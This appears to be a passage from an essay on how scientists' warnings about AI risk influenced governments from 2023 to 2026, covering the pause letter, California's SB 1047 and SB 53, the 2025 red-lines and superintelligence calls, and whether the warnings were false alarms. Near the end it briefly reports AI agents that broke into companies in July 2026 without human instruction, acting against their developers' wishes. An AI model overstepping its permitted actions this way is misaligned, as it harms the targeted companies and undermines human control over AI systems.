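In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two lead negotiators on the AI Act, published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They cited the pause letter directly, sharing some of its concerns but disagreeing with its "more alarmist statements". They promised rules for foundation models within the Act and asked von der Leyen and Biden to convene a summit. But they also gave another reason for acting, which was that the public now had access to powerful AI, and national governments had already agreed in December 2022 that the Act should cover general-purpose systems.

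In the *2023 State of the Union Address*, von der Leyen (2023) quoted the extinction statement in full and called for a body like the climate panel, with scientists, companies and independent experts. She also reminded the Parliament that she had promised AI legislation before taking office, so the warning can be partly credited with her panel proposal but not with the law.

American officials were more guarded. Two days after the pause letter came out, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about it and about the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, she laughed at the delivery of the question and said the administration had seen the letter. She pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October.

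Two months later another reporter asked whether the National Security Council took the extinction statement seriously. John Kirby, its spokesman, replied in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) that the administration had taken AI's promise and perils seriously since coming into office, and was now taking them "extremely seriously". Nobody laughed this time, which may be partly because the second text had better-chosen signatories and the reporter asked about it more soberly. Neither spokesperson announced anything new.

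Biden's executive order, issued two days before the Bletchley summit, concentrated on bias, displaced workers and national security, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), which contrasted this with Sunak's talk of doomsday. At the summit, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an AI Safety Institute right after the British had announced theirs. The commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* was surprised and wondered why the two governments did not work together. National rivalry would explain the timing at least as well as a warning letter from that spring.

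### Other explanations

The main alternative to the warnings as an explanation for government action is the release of ChatGPT. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal opened by playing a clone of his voice reading words that ChatGPT had written. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, then said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". In the Senate Judiciary Committee's published record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), none of the senators' opening statements mentions the pause letter. But the record includes a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, and Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, was one of the three witnesses. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the debate in Sweden, also dates the surge of concern about AI to ChatGPT's release.

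ChatGPT probably explains why governments dealt with AI in 2023, while scientists' warnings help to explain why some of them put catastrophe on the agenda. Politicians who had used ChatGPT could see that it might spread falsehoods or take jobs, and Blumenthal called lost jobs perhaps his biggest nightmare. But they had to learn about more extreme dangers, such as human extinction, from somebody else. The warnings were not a separate cause of political attention, however, because they were partly a result of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

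Sunak had other motives too. Britain wanted influence after leaving the European Union, and critics told ITPro Today that he was courting technology companies while the economy weakened. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Britain focused on existential risk to avoid duplicating work by the Group of Seven. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the AI Act's two lead negotiators, gave the pause letter more credit, saying that everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" until it appeared. He was contrasting the British with his own Parliament, so he had reason to exaggerate, but his timing agrees with the official record.

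Signing the warnings also brought scientists invitations to testify. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell appeared before the Senate in July 2023, alongside Amodei. In Senator Josh Hawley's office's summary of the hearing, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his questions were about the power of Big Tech, supply chains and jobs moving abroad. Politicians can use a hearing that scientists gained through their warnings to pursue other subjects.

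### California's SB 1047

A 2024 California bill was a harder test for scientists' warnings because legislators had to vote on specific duties. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to switch off any model they directly controlled and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm.

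One of the bill's three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The statement had not included measures like the bill.

In August 2024 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill. They called it the bare minimum for regulating the technology effectively. They also called it a light touch compared with the risks, because developers would write and follow their own safety plans and would not need a licence.

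Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the modern boom in neural networks, argued against the bill in *Fortune* the same week. She thought developers would stop sharing their models if they might be liable for what others did with them. University researchers depend on shared models because they cannot afford to train their own. She also objected that the bill did nothing about bias or faked images. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed the bill as well.

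Bengio replied in the same magazine. He pointed out that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, and that legislators had amended it so that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control. This answered part of Li's case. But a company that spends $100 million on a model may still decide not to share it if a court could hold it liable for an attack someone else carried out with the model, and universities would then lose access to the strongest models.

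People on both sides had financial interests. Li had co-founded a start-up, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation sponsored the bill, had co-founded a company that tests AI for safety, and he gave up his shares after critics said he might profit. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged the governor to sign. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

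The scientists' standing did matter in the argument. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House of Representatives, cited Li when she opposed the bill, and praised her as one of the world's leading thinkers on AI. Supporters cited Hinton and Bengio in the same way. Turing Award winners were on both sides, so legislators who could not judge the technical claims could follow whichever eminent scientist already agreed with them.

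The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to California Compute, a website critical of the later veto. The scientists' letter came three months afterwards, so it could not have influenced that vote. Both houses approved an amended version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not name Hinton, Li or any letter. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although a small specialised model might be as dangerous, and that it applied the same standards whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He feared that this would give people a "false sense of security". He did not mention shared models, which were central to Li's argument, though he had voiced concern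 about them earlier that month.

Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and cited as an example the guidance that the American AI Safety Institute was preparing. Governments had set up such institutes a year earlier instead of passing laws, and Newsom could now cite one as a reason to wait.

His theory of what makes AI dangerous has a serious weakness, because a model may already be in use by the time anyone has measured its "actual risks." Cost is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can check it before the model exists. His reasons were also convenient for a governor whose state, as he noted, is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The written record shows no link between the scientists' letter and the veto, although nobody outside his office can say what he made of the letter in private.

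### State law after the veto

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also announced other measures, including a panel to advise on the risks of advanced AI (Crouse, 2024, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). California Compute lists Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, among the panel's members. None of the four people who had written in support of the bill was to lead the panel. On this evidence, scientists who opposed the bill gained more influence with the governor than those who had backed it.

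The panel's conclusions only partly favoured the opponents. In June 2025 it recommended that companies publish their safety practices, that outsiders test their models, and that the law protect employees who report dangers. Wiener put several of these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million. But the law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it does not make them liable for catastrophes in the way SB 1047 would have. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, which gives developers 72 hours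 to report an incident. The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The bill's sponsors had predicted something like this. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the veto a setback but claimed that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Such claims are common after a defeat, but in this case the same senator and two of the three organisations secured a law within a year. The connection between the vetoed bill and that law is firmer than the one between any speech and any letter in 2023, and it depended more on drafting, amendment and lobbying than on famous signatures.

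### The calls of 2025

Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with Bengio, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. A month later the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Red lines, September 2025 | Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
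| Demand | Six-month halt to training the most powerful systems | A "global priority", with no measure | International agreement on verifiable limits | Ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Deadline | Immediately | None | End of 2026 | None |
| Signatures | About 31,800 | Several hundred, by selection | More than 200 people and 70 organisations at launch | Several hundred at launch, over 100,000 later |
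| Official response | Cited by 12 European legislators | Quoted by Sunak and von der Leyen | American rejection of global AI governance two days later | No head of government seems to have taken it up |

Bengio and Russell signed all four texts, and Hinton signed all but the first. The newer signatories mostly came from outside AI. They included former heads of state on the red lines call, and Prince Harry, military leaders and media figures from the American left and right on the superintelligence statement. Nobody appears to have counted the press coverage of all four texts, but the headlines changed. In 2023 the news was that the inventors of AI were afraid of it. By 2025 reporters had told that story many times, and some headlines led with Prince Harry.

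The four texts differ in too many ways to show that officials had tired of warnings. A ban on superintelligence would require far more of governments and companies than calling a risk a priority, so officials had more reason to ignore it even if they respected the signatories as much as before. The US government's attitude had also changed. In February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That year Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name. An administration with Vance's views would probably have rejected the first warning as firmly as the fourth.

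There were more letters in 2026 than ever, yet officials responded more, as the American–Chinese channel for AI incidents shows. The difference was the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July. This also counts against the idea that scientists simply lose authority by repeating their warnings, because officials should then have been hardest to persuade at that point. The pattern fits better with officials reacting to events, and with letters mattering most when an event has just made them believable.

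### The Secretary-General's deadline

In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, UN secretary-general António Guterres also cited the warnings explicitly, telling reporters that the alarm bells were "deafening" and loudest from AI's own developers, and that the world must take them seriously. He responded to the warnings again on 23 November 2026, when he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

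This is close to what the red lines signatories wanted, and the speaker is an official whose organisation could host the negotiations. It also shows how little governments had done about the earlier demand for an agreement by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, they had not reached one, and the new date is almost eleven months after the old one.

Guterres cannot compel any government, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so someone else will have to press governments to meet the deadline. Still, it is easier to hold governments to a dated request from the head of the UN than to a sentence about priorities, because anyone will be able to check in November 2027 whether the framework exists.

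### Was it a false alarm?

The extinction statement has no date and no forecast, and the pause letter raised its fears about propaganda, jobs and loss of control as undated questions. Critics who say that scientists predicted disaster in 2023 and nothing happened are therefore not accurate about these two famous texts. Some signatories gave time frames elsewhere, but those periods have not ended. In 2023 Hinton thought that AI might surpass human intelligence in five to twenty years, and the scientists who met at Ditchley Park that October wrote of a threat "in the coming decades".

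The record since then is mixed. On propaganda, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI fakes had changed the result of the British, French or European elections of 2024. AI has not taken anywhere near all jobs. The signatories' concern about speed looks well founded. METR (November 2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

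Documented incidents have also come closer to what the signatories feared. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. In the July 2026 break-ins, no human had told OpenAI's agents to attack those companies. These incidents support the claim that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes and do real harm, but they are much weaker evidence that such systems could kill everyone.

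A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against a long-term warning. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within twenty years, spread evenly over the period, and that it has no chance of causing one. The probability of three and a half years passing without a catastrophe is about 96 per cent on the first view and 100 per cent on the second, so after such a period the official's confidence in the first view should fall only from 50 per cent to 49. If the first view had instead been that AI had a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within three years, confidence in it should have fallen to about 9 per cent.

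An undated warning therefore cannot be refuted, which is comfortable for the signatories but hurts their credibility, because listeners cannot use it to tell whether the signatories are good judges. Smaller, dated predictions, such as the one about cyberattacks from the London dialogue, provide some evidence of that. A group that got several of them right would be more credible about the larger danger.

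### Officials who called the warnings wrong, and the replies

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, wrote on X in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that people had expected one company's AI to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models were close in ability. This was a fair point against people who had expected that, but neither of the 2023 texts contained such a prediction. His point also looks weaker now, because less than a year later "Pacing the Frontier" warned that automated AI research might be near.

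In 2023 Tudorache made nearly the opposite complaint, telling ITPro Today that it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it". He was criticising Sunak, but the remark also applies to the signatories' warnings, because governments agreed with them and then passed few rules. By this standard the warnings failed, whether or not the danger was real.

Signatories answer that they wanted to start a discussion. Within three weeks of the pause letter's publication, Max Tegmark told Reuters, in a report carried by China Daily (2023), that a key goal had been to "mainstream the conversation" about regulation. Olle Häggström told AIM that the signatories had put safety "on the public agenda" and that the interview itself was a sign of success. That is a low standard, since almost any widely reported letter would meet it.

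Russell defended the timing of the warnings in late 2025, telling *MIT Technology Review* that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2067, nobody would suggest waiting until 2066 to think about it. The comparison is a good reply to people who dismiss a danger only because it is not imminent. But the AI warnings lack anything like the calculation of an asteroid's path, which lets astronomers publish a date that other astronomers can check.

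Another defence of early warnings concerns the burden of proof. Criminal courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and they accept that some guilty people will go free. Price, the philosopher who criticised *Nature*'s editorial, argues that for a danger to the whole species the burden should fall on those who want to set the concern aside. On this view, it is reasonable to accept several warnings that come to nothing for the sake of one that turns out to be right.

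He leaves out how false alarms affect people's response to later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American regions by the share of recent tornado warnings that had been false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people, presumably because fewer took shelter. Residents could tell within the hour that a tornado warning had been false, but nobody can yet tell whether the 2023 warnings about AI were, so any loss of trust in the signatories would come from impatience or from predictions that other people made.
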